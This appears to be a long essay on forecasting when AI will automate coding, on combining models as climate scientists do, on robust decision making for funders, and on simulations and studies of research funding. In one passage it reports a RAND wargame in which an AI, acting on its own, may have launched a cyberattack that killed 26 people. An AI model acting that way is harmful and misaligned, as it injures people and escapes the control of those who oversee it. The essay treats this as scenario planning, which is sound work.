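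The other new anchor is revenue. The forecasters fit a curve relating the leading AI company's annualised revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, then guess how much revenue a company would have when it develops an Automated Coder. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The forecasters acknowledge that revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers. Readers of the AI Futures Project's post added that competition could hold revenue down even as AI improves, and that generous financing could raise it without any improvement in AI.

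Each forecaster chose his own weights for the three anchors. They gave uplift the most weight because its threshold is clearer and its growth looks closer to exponential. According to one reader who quoted the project's website, Kokotajlo's forecast gives uplift 49.9% of the weight and has a median of October 2027. That is earlier than the simplified version's date because the full model allows for AI speeding up its own development.

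All three anchors gave similar dates. Kokotajlo had guessed the inputs without working out what they implied, and he became slightly more confident when the dates agreed. Lifland and colleagues called the agreement a somewhat encouraging sign of robustness.

Encouragingly, the date no longer depends entirely on the disputed shape of the time horizon curve. But each anchor mainly determines how capable AI must become before it fully automates coding. The rest of the model, including the assumed growth in computing power, staff and software, is the same in all three cases. If effective compute grew at half the expected rate, all three dates would move later and might still agree.

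The inputs aren't independent either. The same people guessed them for every anchor, and acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favoured their existing views. They tried to choose the inputs before seeing the results, but Lifland saw the simplified uplift model's results before he chose his uplift inputs. All the forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Although the forecasts agreed, November still brought a surprise, when METR's report implied a speed-up that even Lifland and colleagues' most aggressive August forecast had given less than a 4% chance.

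### One set of equations, three forecasts

The three forecasters used the same equations but chose their own inputs, then adjusted the results for whatever they thought the model left out. Their final forecasts for the Automated Coder, as Lifland and colleagues published them, were:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | Median | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
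| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo moved the model's date one month earlier, because AI progress at 75% of the pace in *AI 2027* would produce an Automated Coder in mid-2027. Lifland moved his later to allow for undiscovered mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. Halstead thought the model was too confident. With his inputs, it gave a 70% chance by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He lowered these to 60% and 80%, partly because he suspected that poor judgement or alignment might limit AI systems' usefulness for coding even as their technical skill grew.

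The early ends of these forecasts are five months apart, so the forecasters largely agree about how soon an Automated Coder could arrive. The late ends are 40 years apart. The forecasters disagree about how long it might take if the model is wrong, and the equations they share can't help them estimate this. This small ensemble is therefore more useful to someone preparing for an early arrival than to someone deciding whether to start a 20-year programme.

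A commenter on a forum copy of the post told Lifland and colleagues that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts for a later milestone had not moved closer together as the date approached. The project replied that this was somewhat concerning and, in another reply, promised more discussion. Discussion is worthwhile if it brings out evidence that one of them has missed. But if they only compromise on a number between their forecasts, their errors become more alike, and readers lose a useful sign of how much the forecasts depend on personal judgement.

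### What climate scientists learned

Climate scientists have been combining models for much longer. Their best-known collection, the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, takes simulations from whichever institutions have the resources and interest to contribute, so nobody designed it to cover the possible errors evenly. Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2019), in *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles*, warn that agreement within such a collection may not show that a result is robust. Research groups share ideas, data and even code, and some models with different names are nearly duplicates. Weighting every model equally therefore counts the same assumptions several times.

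One study that Abramowitz and colleagues review counted the major components, such as the ocean or the atmosphere, that climate models had in common. Sharing even one identical component made two models' results measurably closer. Other researchers grouped models by their output alone, and the resulting family tree closely reflected which components the models shared.

Models chosen only for how well they match past data could produce a worse average than models chosen at random, according to work cited by Abramowitz and colleagues. Several of the best performers may be closely related, and related models share mistakes.

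Some AI timelines models are also based on earlier ones. Davidson's 2023 takeoff model kept much of Cotra's approach, and Kwa started from the AI Futures Model. A reader who treats these four models as independent evidence for early dates counts some assumptions more than once.

Abramowitz and colleagues point out that models should agree about processes that observations have established, and need to be independent only where the evidence is weak. AI modellers can therefore use the same figures for past growth in computing power with little harm. But the evidence for how effective compute affects the automation of research is weak, so an ensemble needs models that treat this link differently. Kwa's model and the AI Futures Model both assume that more effective compute will keep bringing more automation.

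### Deciding with an ensemble

Roussos and colleagues ask how a non-expert should act on models that disagree. Their example is a company that insures American houses against hurricanes. One leading supplier gives insurers a weighted average of 13 models, some of which rest on incompatible theories about the Atlantic. The same average can come from models that nearly agree or from models that differ widely, so an insurer that uses only the average will set the same price in both cases. The weights are also doubtful, because the records contain only about 300 storms, a third of them major, and different ways of scoring the models favour different ones.

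They adapt a method that Brian Hill developed, the confidence approach:

1. Start with the best-supported estimate and build wider ranges around it by adding more models.
2. Label the ranges low, medium or high confidence. A wider range deserves more confidence because it rules out less.
3. Decide how much confidence the decision needs, given what is at stake.
4. Take the narrowest range that provides it, and choose the option with the best worst-case expected result within that range.

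In the worked example, ten models put the yearly chance of a hurricane hitting a city at between 0.61% and 0.92%, with a weighted average of 0.72%. A policy pays out $100,000, and holding that sum in reserve costs $5,000 a year, so the average implies a minimum price of $5,720. Underwriters who distrust the average sometimes inflate it, and doubling the probability would raise the price to $6,440. For a moderately important decision, the confidence approach uses a range of 0.68% to 0.76% and bases the price on the top of that range, which gives $5,760. This caution adds $40 to the minimum price, compared with $720 for the arbitrary doubling.

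The August forecasts can illustrate the same reasoning for a funder considering a hypothetical training programme that returns four times its cost if the Automated Coder arrives after January 2030, and nothing otherwise. The chance of that later arrival is about 50% in Lifland's forecast, 40% in Halstead's and a little over 10% in Kokotajlo's. For a small grant, the funder might rely on the middle forecast, expect a return of 1.6 times the cost, and make the grant. Before committing most of its money, the funder might want a range that includes all three forecasts. At the low end, the expected return is less than half the cost, so the funder would decline.

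The method's main benefit is that a funder decides in advance how much confidence each kind of decision needs, which makes it harder to choose a forecast because it favors the project. The method doesn't determine how cautious the funder should be, and a funder who insists on the widest range for every decision will rarely fund anything uncertain.

### When every model may be wrong

Sometimes even the widest range is too narrow. Roussos and colleagues discuss climate scientists who argue that their models give only a set of outcomes that nobody should rule out, and that further research would probably widen this set. They consider this view extreme, but say that where it holds, the models' full range deserves only low confidence, and an important decision may need a wider range than any model supports.

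To allow for this, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change takes a range covering 90% of model results for future temperature and says only that the actual temperature has a more than 66% chance of falling within it. The panel bases the reduction on expert judgement, much as Halstead did when he cut 90% to 80%.

A forecaster can make the allowance explicit by adding a term for an error that all the models share:

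P = (1 − u) × P(ensemble) + u × P(other)

Here u is the probability of such an error, and P(other) is the forecaster's estimate if the error exists. If the ensemble gives a 90% chance by 2035, u is 20% and P(other) is 30%, the result is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78%. Nobody can measure u, but for AI models it can't be tiny. The AI 2027 model contained an important coding error. Until the August update, its replacement ignored the time companies need to retrain AI systems with new algorithms, and correcting that made takeoff somewhat slower. The AI Futures Project expects there may be similar omissions it hasn't thought of.

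### A more diverse ensemble

A less accurate model can be worth adding if its errors are different. Averaging a model with an equally accurate one whose errors have a 0.8 correlation with its own reduces the error variance by 10%. Averaging it with a model that has twice the error variance but uncorrelated errors reduces it by 25%, because (1 + 2)/4 = 0.75. So an ensemble of models for AI safety strategy should include some that specialists in the leading approach find crude.

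The AI Futures Model and Kwa's simpler one could represent that approach, preferably counted together as one model. Davidson's semi-informative priors, which rely on how often ambitious research goals have succeeded, would add evidence that doesn't depend on current benchmarks. An ensemble also needs a model in which a shortage of computing power for experiments limits progress, and one that allows for war, regulation or a broken supply chain. Forecasts from people who use no formal model would help too, provided they haven't copied the published medians.

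Epoch AI's GATE model would add an economic view, in which investment pays for the computing power to train and run AI, AI automates more work, and the gains feed back into investment. Its predicted dates would deserve little weight, since Epoch AI warns that GATE's numbers are much less reliable than the broad patterns it produces. The program may also fail to find the right solution for some settings, so Epoch AI advises users to change the inputs slightly and see whether the results jump. GATE would be more useful for showing what could happen if investors lost patience.

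The ensemble should also draw on more than one company's data, since Anthropic's figures now influence so many forecasts. Its models should all forecast the same near-term quantities, so that people can eventually weight each model by its accuracy. One reader of the August update suggested American unemployment and Anthropic's quarterly revenue. Forecasting three such quantities every quarter for two years would give 24 results per model, though a single surprise could affect many of them at once.

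## How can a funder or government choose well when no model is trusted?

A diverse ensemble still leaves a funder with several answers and no agreed way to weight them. Researchers call it deep uncertainty when the people involved don't know, or can't agree on, the right model or its probabilities. One response is to use models to find the conditions in which a plan would fail, instead of using them to predict the future.

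### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed the best-known method of this kind, robust decision making, around 2000. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert 2025) describes the method's aim as better decisions rather than better predictions.

The method grew out of an argument at RAND about combat simulations. In 1982, while a British task force was sailing to the Falkland Islands, sceptics challenged RAND's modellers to predict the war. The modellers declined, because they thought the simulations offered insight and not predictions. The sceptics wondered what such insight was worth. Robust decision making gives one answer: a model that is too uncertain to predict anything can still show which plans depend on which assumptions, if analysts run it enough times. It has five steps:

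1. List the strategies on offer, the uncertainties outside the planners' control, the relationships between actions and results (usually a computer model), and the goals.
2. Run each strategy through hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of assumptions.
3. Search the results for the conditions that best separate the futures in which a strategy meets its goals from those in which it fails.
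4. Compare the trade-offs, for example by working out how likely the bad conditions would have to be before another strategy became the better choice.
5. Revise the strategies to repair their weaknesses, then test the new versions in the same way.

In an ordinary analysis, people agree on the assumptions before calculating the best choice, but people who disagree about the assumptions may still agree on a choice. Analysts often score each strategy by its regret, which is how much worse it does in a given future than the best strategy for that future. A robust strategy has low regret in a wide range of futures.

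### A test on climate policy

David Robalino and Lempert used an early version of the method in 2000 to ask whether governments that tax carbon should also subsidise cleaner technology. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020) uses their study as its main example. Robalino and Lempert's model simulated businesses choosing between energy technologies and had 30 uncertain inputs. They selected 1,611 futures that reproduced economic growth and energy use from 1950 to 2000. Emissions in the middle of this century still differed by up to a factor of ten across these futures.

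Robalino and Lempert compared a tax, a subsidy, both and neither. The tax alone did best if climate damage was small and businesses took up new technology readily. In most other futures, the combination did best, often beating the tax by a lot. Where the tax did better, the combination was only slightly worse. A government could therefore choose the combination without settling on a probability for serious climate damage. They then used a computer to vary the inputs they had held fixed, and it found no plausible future that would overturn this result.

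All 1,611 futures came from one set of equations, so the study mostly tested uncertainty about the numbers in them. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) also varies the model's structure. It calculates the regret of each candidate policy under each version of the model, then picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Allowing for model uncertainty this way favours faster emissions cuts.

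Neither study shows that governments that follow such advice do better. Mogensen and Thorstad think the method is too young to have a useful track record, since the policies it informs play out over decades. RAND uses the method for water, energy and coastal planning, where planners at least know roughly how a reservoir or a sea wall works.

### Early, middle or late

Suppose a funder can either pay for urgent research that uses existing techniques or build the field by training people and founding institutions. Powerful AI might arrive early, late or in between. The table gives invented payoffs, with the regret in brackets.

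| Plan | Early arrival | Middle | Late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent research | 10 (0) | 4 (2) | 1 (9) | 9 |
| Building the field | 1 (9) | 6 (0) | 10 (0) | 9 |
| Even split | 5.5 (4.5) | 5 (1) | 5.5 (4.5) | 4.5 |

If AI arrives late, urgent research yields 1 when building the field would have yielded 10, so its regret is 9. A funder who follows the minimax regret rule chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest, which here is the even split. No other division does as well, because moving money towards either kind of work raises the regret in one of the outer columns.

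A funder who maximises expected value would never strictly prefer the split. Its result in every future is the average of the other two plans' results, so its expected value is also their average, which can't exceed the higher of the two. If all the dates are equally likely, the expected value is 5 for urgent research, 5.67 for building the field and 5.33 for the split. If the middle date has a 20% chance, urgent research is the best plan when the chance of early arrival is above about 42%, and building the field is best when it's below that. The fourth step of robust decision making is meant to produce results like this threshold. Even people who can't agree on the chance of early arrival may agree on whether it's above or below 42%.

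The example also assumes that half the money does half the good, but in Cook and Corlouer's spending model, half the money achieves about 81% as much research progress. If both kinds of work followed that pattern, the split would score 8.9, 8.1 and 8.9. It would then have a higher expected value than either pure plan unless the funder was very confident about the timing. If the only possibilities were early and late arrival, putting all the money into one plan would be better only if the arrival time it suits had a probability above 88%.

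### Plans that change course

A funder can commit money in stages. Under an adaptive plan, it takes some action immediately, identifies signposts (trends or events that would show an assumption failing), and decides in advance how to respond to each. The policies in the carbon study worked like this. The tax rose every year but dropped back to its starting level in a recession, and the subsidy ended once the technology had either won a set share of the market or failed to win a smaller share by a deadline.

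In the AI example, the funder could spend half the money now on an even split and hold the rest until a signpost shows when AI will arrive. If the signpost is right, the funder puts all the remaining money into the best plan. The payoffs are 7.75 for early arrival, 5.5 for the middle and 7.75 for late, and the largest regret falls from 4.5 to 2.25. With equal probabilities, the expected value is 7, which is higher than for any fixed plan.

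The adaptive plan does worse than the simple split if the signpost fails. If AI arrives early but the signpost points to late arrival, the payoff is 3.25 and the regret is 6.75. If AI arrives before any signpost appears, the reserved money does no good, and the regret is 7.25. If the signpost appears in time, it only has to be right more often than wrong for the adaptive plan to beat the split on average, but the adaptive plan's worst case is still worse than the split's.

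Outsiders can't check METR's November estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic, though it looks like a natural signpost of early arrival. Published forecasts change too often to use alone. A funder who followed every revision by the AI Futures Project would have changed course twice between December 2025 and April 2026. Mengesha (2026) warns in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that false alarms damage a trigger's credibility and create pressure to relax it, while missed alarms let harm build up unnoticed. A funder can reduce false alarms by waiting for several signs to agree, but that leaves less time to act.

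### The case for good enough

Minimax regret considers only each plan's worst future. Lempert and his colleagues more often recommend looking for a plan that performs acceptably across as many futures as possible, a rule that Mogensen and Thorstad examine under the name robust satisficing. (To satisfice is to accept an option that is good enough instead of seeking the best.)

The main argument for robust satisficing is that the best plan under someone's best-guess probabilities may be poor, or even catastrophic, under other probabilities that the evidence doesn't rule out. Mogensen and Thorstad compare these probability distributions to the members of a committee. In an ordinary election, each member votes for the plan with the highest expected value. Robust satisficing works like approval voting, where each member can vote for every plan that seems good enough.

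The next table applies both kinds of vote to the AI example. The committee contains every possible set of probabilities for the three arrival dates, all with equal weight, and a plan is good enough if its expected payoff is at least 5.

| Plan | Members who rank it best | Members who find it good enough |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent research | 41% | 46% |
| Building the field | 59% | 64% |
| Even split | 0% | 100% |

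Building the field wins the ordinary election, and the split wins under approval voting. Mogensen and Thorstad favour approval voting because ordinary elections can divide the vote between versions of the same policy. Suppose the funder lists university posts and fellowships as separate ways to build the field. Each is slightly better for half of the members who had voted for field-building, so each gets about 30% and urgent research wins with 41%, though only the list has changed. Under approval voting, both versions keep nearly all their support. This matters because planners can divide any policy into as many versions as they like.

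A funder who satisfices still has to decide what counts as good enough. If the standard rises from 5 to 6, no member approves of the split, which never yields more than 5.5, and building the field wins with 44%. Mogensen and Thorstad found no guidance in the literature on how small a regret must be to count as small. Presumably each decision maker chooses a standard, and in this example that choice determines which option wins.

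### Objections and replies

Results based on regret depend on which options people list, including options that nobody chooses. Suppose the funder could also save all the money for a late arrival, with payoffs of 0, 0 and 16. This raises the best possible payoff for late arrival, so the largest regrets become 15 for urgent research, 9 for building the field, 10.5 for the split and 10 for saving. The funder should now build the field, although the only change was adding a plan that the funder rejects. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer a fixed standard, such as a minimum level of income per person, to one based on regret. They also argue that a catastrophe is just as bad if no available policy could have prevented it, whereas regret would then be zero.

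Even with a fixed standard, the choice still depends on which futures people list. In the AI example, a funder who used minimax regret but left out late arrival would put 82% of the money into urgent research instead of half. Analysts can have a computer search for awkward futures, as Robalino and Lempert did, and can invite people with different views to add their own. But the computer can only vary what the model contains. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, note that decision theory requires people to specify the possible states of the world in advance, so it covers uncertainty about those states but not possibilities that nobody has thought of.

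Extreme cases can also determine the choice. Minimax regret ignores probabilities, so a funder who gave early arrival a 90% chance and the other dates 5% each would still choose the even split, giving up about two fifths of the expected payoff. If the funder added a future in which urgent research has a payoff of 100 and building the field has a payoff of zero, the rule would put 92% of the money into urgent research, even if that future had a one-in-a-million chance. Robust satisficing avoids this because it counts an extreme future as only one among many. But it would also give an almost perfect score to a plan that is acceptable in 99% of futures and ends in human extinction in the rest, so a funder worried about extinction would need a separate limit on that risk.

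The hardest objection for the method's defenders is that it still depends on unstated probabilities. To say that a plan is good enough for 64% of the committee, the funder has to decide how much each member counts. If one member has the correct probabilities and the funder doesn't know which, equal weights imply a one-third chance for each arrival date. The funder could then maximise expected value using the same weights that made the split look unbeatable, and would choose to build the field instead.

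Mogensen and Thorstad reply on the method's behalf that the evidence may be too thin to support any precise set of probabilities. In that case, no member of the committee is correct, and the weights don't express each member's chance of being correct. They are unsure how many people will find this convincing. Researchers in the field often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that correct ones exist. The reply also fails when analysts count futures instead of probability distributions, as they usually do, because exactly one future will happen.

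A plan can also be good enough even though another plan is better in every future, so the first step is to discard any such plan. Dominitz and Manski report near-unanimous agreement on this step, but say no single rule is best for choosing among the remaining plans. In the AI example, none of the three original plans can be discarded this way.

These objections count against using the method to choose the best strategy, which Lempert and his colleagues don't claim it does. The objections matter less if a funder uses the method to find out what a choice depends on. For instance, the 42% threshold for urgent research follows from the payoffs and the 20% chance of the middle date, whichever decision rule the funder prefers.

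### What people have done for AI

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a full quantitative application of robust decision making to AI strategy, governance or safety grantmaking. The existing work consists of proposals, scenario exercises and lists of actions that seem sensible in any future.

RAND's main recent case for these methods is *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert 2025), which argues that they suit a period when some transformation of society is inevitable and experts are sure to be surprised. The argument is general, and the abstract discusses the growth of human activity and its effects on the planet without mentioning AI.

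Mengesha applies the idea to AI companies' safety policies. Several companies have promised to adopt stronger safeguards when a model passes a set capability threshold, which is a kind of adaptive plan. But the triggers are internal to each company and barely cover crises that span several fields, such as a cyberattack that disables safety systems in biology laboratories. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they have set aside. A company might forfeit a bond if it failed to act when its trigger was met. The proposal includes no simulation, so it doesn't show which plans would work.

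Contributors to AI safety forums have suggested building models that generate tens of thousands of futures and creating a consultancy to adapt them for individual think tanks. One acknowledged risk is that think tanks using the same basic model would all fail in the same situations.

RAND has also explored possible AI crises through games. Rich Girven reports that its researchers ran 52 sessions using nine scenarios, totalling more than 1,400 player hours, to prepare people rather than predict events. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions in which players acted as senior American officials after a cyberattack on robots, vehicles and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The players didn't know who was responsible. If it was China, they wanted to prepare for military confrontation, but if it was an AI acting on its own, they wanted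 China's help to contain it, and they couldn't do both.

The players therefore looked for responses that made sense whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. They also wanted a faster way to identify the attacker, which would serve as a signpost. This follows the logic of robust decision making, but four two-hour discussions can't show how often those responses would succeed or what they would cost. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), which sets out five futures to inform decisions under deep uncertainty, has the same limit. Five scenarios can help planners imagine more possibilities, but they cover far fewer combinations of assumptions than a computer search.

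About 80 people from government, industry and research discussed "no-regrets" actions at the US Capitol in September 2025, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), published the following January. They disagreed about when advanced AI would arrive but broadly agreed on preparations that don't depend on the date. The federation drew up six options for the American government:

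- define advanced AI by what it can do, with signposts for dangerous capabilities
- build the capacity to test AI systems independently
- plan and rehearse for crises
- set up trusted channels for AI companies to share information
- create a central office to coordinate the response to AI risks
- work more closely with allies

Most of these are probably worth doing, but calling them "no-regrets" is an overstatement. In the technical sense, an action has no regret only if no alternative would have been better in any future. A testing centre that turns out to be unnecessary will have used money and skilled staff that were needed elsewhere, and the federation's report compares neither costs nor alternatives. It also proposes signposts without tying each one to a response, so officials could see that one had been reached and still have to decide what to do.

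A full application could reuse much of the existing modelling. The AI Futures Model and Kwa's simpler one can already generate thousands of arrival dates, and a model with a ceiling on computing power for experiments would add a different structure. The missing part is how much an action reduces the risk it targets. Nobody can say how much a research grant lowers the chance of catastrophe, whereas a water agency can calculate how much a new reservoir will hold. Analysts could test a very wide range of assumed effects, but they might find that every plan fails in a large share of futures.

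A funder could avoid this problem by asking only whether each project would finish before the AI systems it concerns arrive, which depends on dates and not on how much good the project would do. The funder could then run a portfolio of two-, five- and ten-year projects through several timelines models to see which projects finish in time under most of them and which finish in time only if one disputed assumption holds.

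## When has central direction of research beaten many independent projects?

After setting a budget, a funder must still decide who chooses the research. In a directed programme, a central body picks the goal and the main route and assigns the work. In an exploratory portfolio, many people choose the projects, or one funder chooses them based on different assumptions, and most of the projects may fail. Evidence on which approach does better comes from simulations of scientists, comparisons of real funding schemes and the history of large programmes. The simulations allow the cleanest comparisons, but their equations are at least as uncertain as those in the models behind AI safety strategy.

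### Searching an unknown landscape

Most of the simulations build on the model in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009), which represents a research topic as a map. Each point is one approach to the topic, meaning a combination of question, instruments, methods and background theory, and neighbouring points are similar approaches. The height of a point is the importance of what a scientist would discover by taking that approach. Scientists learn about the map only by visiting points or noticing where others have been.

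Weisberg and Muldoon simulated scientists exploring a map of 10,201 points, with two hills on a flat plain. They compared three kinds of scientist. Controls climb when they can and ignore everyone else, followers prefer points that others have already visited, and mavericks prefer points that nobody has visited. Groups of ten controls took an average of 6,075 steps to find both summits, while groups of ten mavericks took 80. Four hundred followers explored 17% of the hills, and adding ten mavericks raised this to 28%. Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that mavericks lead followers to better parts of the map. Since unusual research probably costs more, they thought the best community would have many followers and a few mavericks.

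*Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson, 2015) found errors in two of the program's three search rules. Controls on flat ground stood still 98% of the time. Isolated followers walked back and forth between two points forever, because the code accepted an equally good point where the rule required a better one. Scientists who wandered at random until they reached a hill found both summits in an average of 249 steps, about 24 times as fast as the controls.

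With the follower rule corrected, mavericks didn't help followers. A group of 100 followers explored 23% of the hills by themselves and 21% when 50 mavericks joined them. Total exploration rose only because the mavericks were exploring too.

Alexander and colleagues also argued that a uniform community can do better than a mixed one. They simulated "swarm" scientists, who steer by the positions and directions of their neighbours. Two hundred of them explored nearly all of the hills within 500 steps, compared with 51% for 200 mavericks. The comparison is unfair to the mavericks because they stop when they reach a summit. Swarm scientists also have an occasional flash of insight about the way to the summit, which the other kinds lack, as Sakamoto (2023) points out in *Is Lottery a Better Way of Resource Distribution Than Baseline Funding?*. Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor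 revisited*, rebuilt the model with assumptions she found more plausible and did find that mixing explorers and followers helps under certain conditions.

The shape of the map matters more than any of these errors. On a smooth hill, similar approaches have similar value, so other people's discoveries are a useful guide. Alexander and colleagues tried another kind of map, in which a scientist's position is a list of beliefs and the value of each belief depends on several others. Copying other scientists' improvements made progress more than three times as fast in a typical run when similar lists had similar values, but it made almost no difference to how well the scientists did when the values were random. Nobody knows which kind of map a real field resembles. Sakamoto defends the smooth version by arguing that an important paper usually leads to a string of successful papers along similar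 lines, which would be rare if small changes ruined an approach.

### A central funder with limited sight

In these models the scientists decide what to study. Avin, in *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration*, added a central funder that chooses among their proposals. Each project lasts two to seven years. When it ends, the scientist proposes the best neighbouring project and competes with newcomers, who start at random points on the map. About one applicant in five succeeds. Avin compared five funding rules over 50 simulated years:

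| Rule | Projects that get money |
|---|---|
| Perfect foresight | The most important ones, wherever they are on the map |
| Peer review | The most important ones among those similar to past projects |
| Lottery | A random selection |
| Half and half | Half by peer review, half at random from unfamiliar ground |
| Incumbents only | Those of scientists who already have funding |

A project's importance also changes over time. Once someone completes a project, repeating it is worth nothing. A major discovery makes similar projects less valuable because they are no longer novel. It also creates a new hill at a random place.

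On maps of at least 100 by 100 points, the lottery and the half-and-half rule produced more important discoveries than peer review. With all three kinds of change operating, they did about as well as choosing projects with perfect foresight. Peer review kept funding familiar ground where earlier discoveries had used up much of the value, while new hills appeared beyond the area the reviewers could judge. The lottery funded some poor projects but also sent scientists to those hills. On small maps the choice of rule mattered much less because scientists soon covered the ground under any rule.

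The result depends on how far from past work a project can be before reviewers can no longer judge it. Avin set this limit at two steps, based on a study in which reviewers' scores fell sharply once more than 70% of a proposal's key terms were new to the literature. He reasoned that if neighbouring projects are 50% to 70% alike, projects three steps apart are only 6% to 25% alike. Multiplying the similarities actually gives 12% to 34%, so the limit might be three steps. The lottery still did better than peer review with a limit of three steps, but its advantage disappeared with higher limits. The half-and-half rule did better than peer review even with a limit of four or five steps.

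Each figure is an average of only five runs, and Avin warns against basing policy directly on one idealised model. The model's funder also doesn't direct research but only chooses among proposals, as most public funding agencies do. Avin's result is therefore evidence against relying on reviewers to recognise unfamiliar ideas, but it doesn't test a programme that sets a goal and assigns work towards it. Weisberg and Muldoon had already excluded that case. They regard a race to a single answer, such as the human genome sequence, as a different kind of problem from open-ended research, because the community mainly needs the answer quickly.

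### Lotteries or equal funding

In Avin's model, the lottery benefits from newcomers who can start anywhere. Sakamoto doubts this assumption, since most new scientists train in existing laboratories and begin near their supervisors' work. His model therefore includes a setting for how many newcomers come from other fields. It also includes a basic grant for every scientist, which Avin left out.

Sakamoto simulated 20 scientists who share 50 units of money each round. Part of the money goes to the five who made the most important discoveries in the previous round. The rest goes either to five lottery winners or equally to all 20. A scientist who does no research for two rounds in a row leaves the field.

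When fewer than about a fifth of newcomers came from other fields, equal funding clearly did better than the lottery. When more did, the lottery was slightly better, but the two were close. The main reason is how long people last on unpromising ground, which Sakamoto calculates for a scientist who never wins competitive money:

α = (1 − n/N) + (n/N) × e^(−M/n)

expected rounds before leaving = (1 + α) / α²

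In the model, some scientists share the non-competitive money, and each has some chance of doing no research in a given round. If 60% of the money is competitive, the non-competitive money totals 20 units, and one of these scientists lasts about 3 rounds under the lottery and 10 under equal funding. If only 20% is competitive, the scientist still lasts about 3 rounds under the lottery but 62 under equal funding. Equal funding gives people time to cross a valley and find another hill, while under the lottery most of them leave and are replaced by trainees from established laboratories.

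Sakamoto confirmed Avin's broader result for a field wide open to newcomers, where giving 60% to 80% of the money to the best performers and spreading the rest worked better than either extreme. But in a closed field, pure competition did better than any split that included a lottery. The case for funding unfamiliar work is therefore stronger than the case for using lotteries to do it.

Equal funding can leave each scientist with too little money to do useful research. In the model, a tenth of the money always buys a tenth of the research, but Sakamoto acknowledges that a very small grant might pay for none. Suppose 20 scientists share 100 units and the smallest useful experiment costs 25. If each gets 5 units, none can run an experiment, but the same money could fund four scientists to run one each.

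Some funders already use lotteries. *Mavericks and Lotteries* (Avin, 2018) describes one that New Zealand's Health Research Council began in 2013 and another at the Volkswagen Foundation in Germany. Peer review also depends partly on luck. Sakamoto cites a study that resampled the scores of Australian review panels and found that only 255 of 620 successful proposals would have won funding every time. But lotteries may save less effort than their supporters hope, since another study Sakamoto cites found that applicants spent as long on their proposals as before.

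In *Should we fund research randomly?*, Bedessem (2019) objects that truly isolated projects are rarer than lottery supporters assume. Most projects share techniques and questions with other work, so reviewers have something to judge them by. In the 1941 experiments that linked genes to enzymes, for example, the biologists chose nutrients that also interested food companies. Neither this argument nor the simulations measure what lotteries achieve. Good Science Project's *High-Risk, High-Reward Research* proposes testing this by having an agency randomly choose which groups of applications face a lottery and compare the results.

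### Freedom and tolerance of failure

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) provides better evidence from real laboratories. It compares biologists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American charity, with similar biologists who depended on the government's National Institutes of Health (NIH). Howard Hughes appoints people for about five years and usually renews them at least once. It lets them change direction, is lenient at the first review, and gives those it drops two more years of funding. A typical NIH grant lasted three to five years, paid for a specified project and was hard to renew after a failure.

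The sample contained 73 scientists the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995. Azoulay and colleagues compared them with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, because the institute chose people who were already outstanding and a comparison with ordinary scientists would have been misleading. They estimated each person's chance of appointment from factors such as career stage, type of laboratory, past NIH funding and earlier highly cited papers, and gave more weight to prize winners who resembled the appointees. They also looked at how each scientist's work changed over time. MIT News reports that the study followed the scientists until 2006 and used a second comparison group of 92 people with NIH grants for especially promising work.

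Compared with the prize winners, the institute's scientists published 39% more papers and 96% more papers in the most-cited 1%. They also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work. They changed topics more after appointment, and their papers used newer keywords. Azoulay and colleagues interpret the extra poorly cited papers as a sign that these scientists were taking more risks, rather than simply being better. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because poorly cited papers made up a slightly smaller share of their output than of the prize winners'. The share of their papers in the top 1% was about 40% higher.

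The method can't rule out that the institute's panels saw promise that the data don't record. The appointees also had generous budgets, and their new status may have attracted citations. But they also changed topics, which fits the explanation that they used their freedom.

The study mainly tests the effects of freedom and tolerance of failure, not decentralisation. The institute is a central body that concentrates money on a small elite of researchers, but it doesn't tell them what to study. The results are a reason not to hold creative researchers to a detailed plan, whoever funds them. Azoulay and colleagues give the example of Mario Capecchi, whom NIH reviewers urged in 1980 to drop a project on altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put nearly all his effort into it anyway and shared a Nobel Prize in 2007 for the work it led to.

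### Grant size and active management

Studies of how widely to spread money come closer to testing decentralisation. Sakamoto cites a 2020 review that found that research performance tends to peak at intermediate grant sizes, and that current systems tend to concentrate money too much. *The effectiveness of Japanese public funding to generate emerging topics in life science and medicine* (Ohniwa, Takeyasu and Hibino, 2023) found that scientists with larger grants worked on more emerging topics, but that grants of less than 5 million yen a year produced the most of these per yen. These results favour many grants over a few huge ones in ordinary laboratory science. They don't apply to a telescope or a vaccine trial, which can't begin on a small budget.

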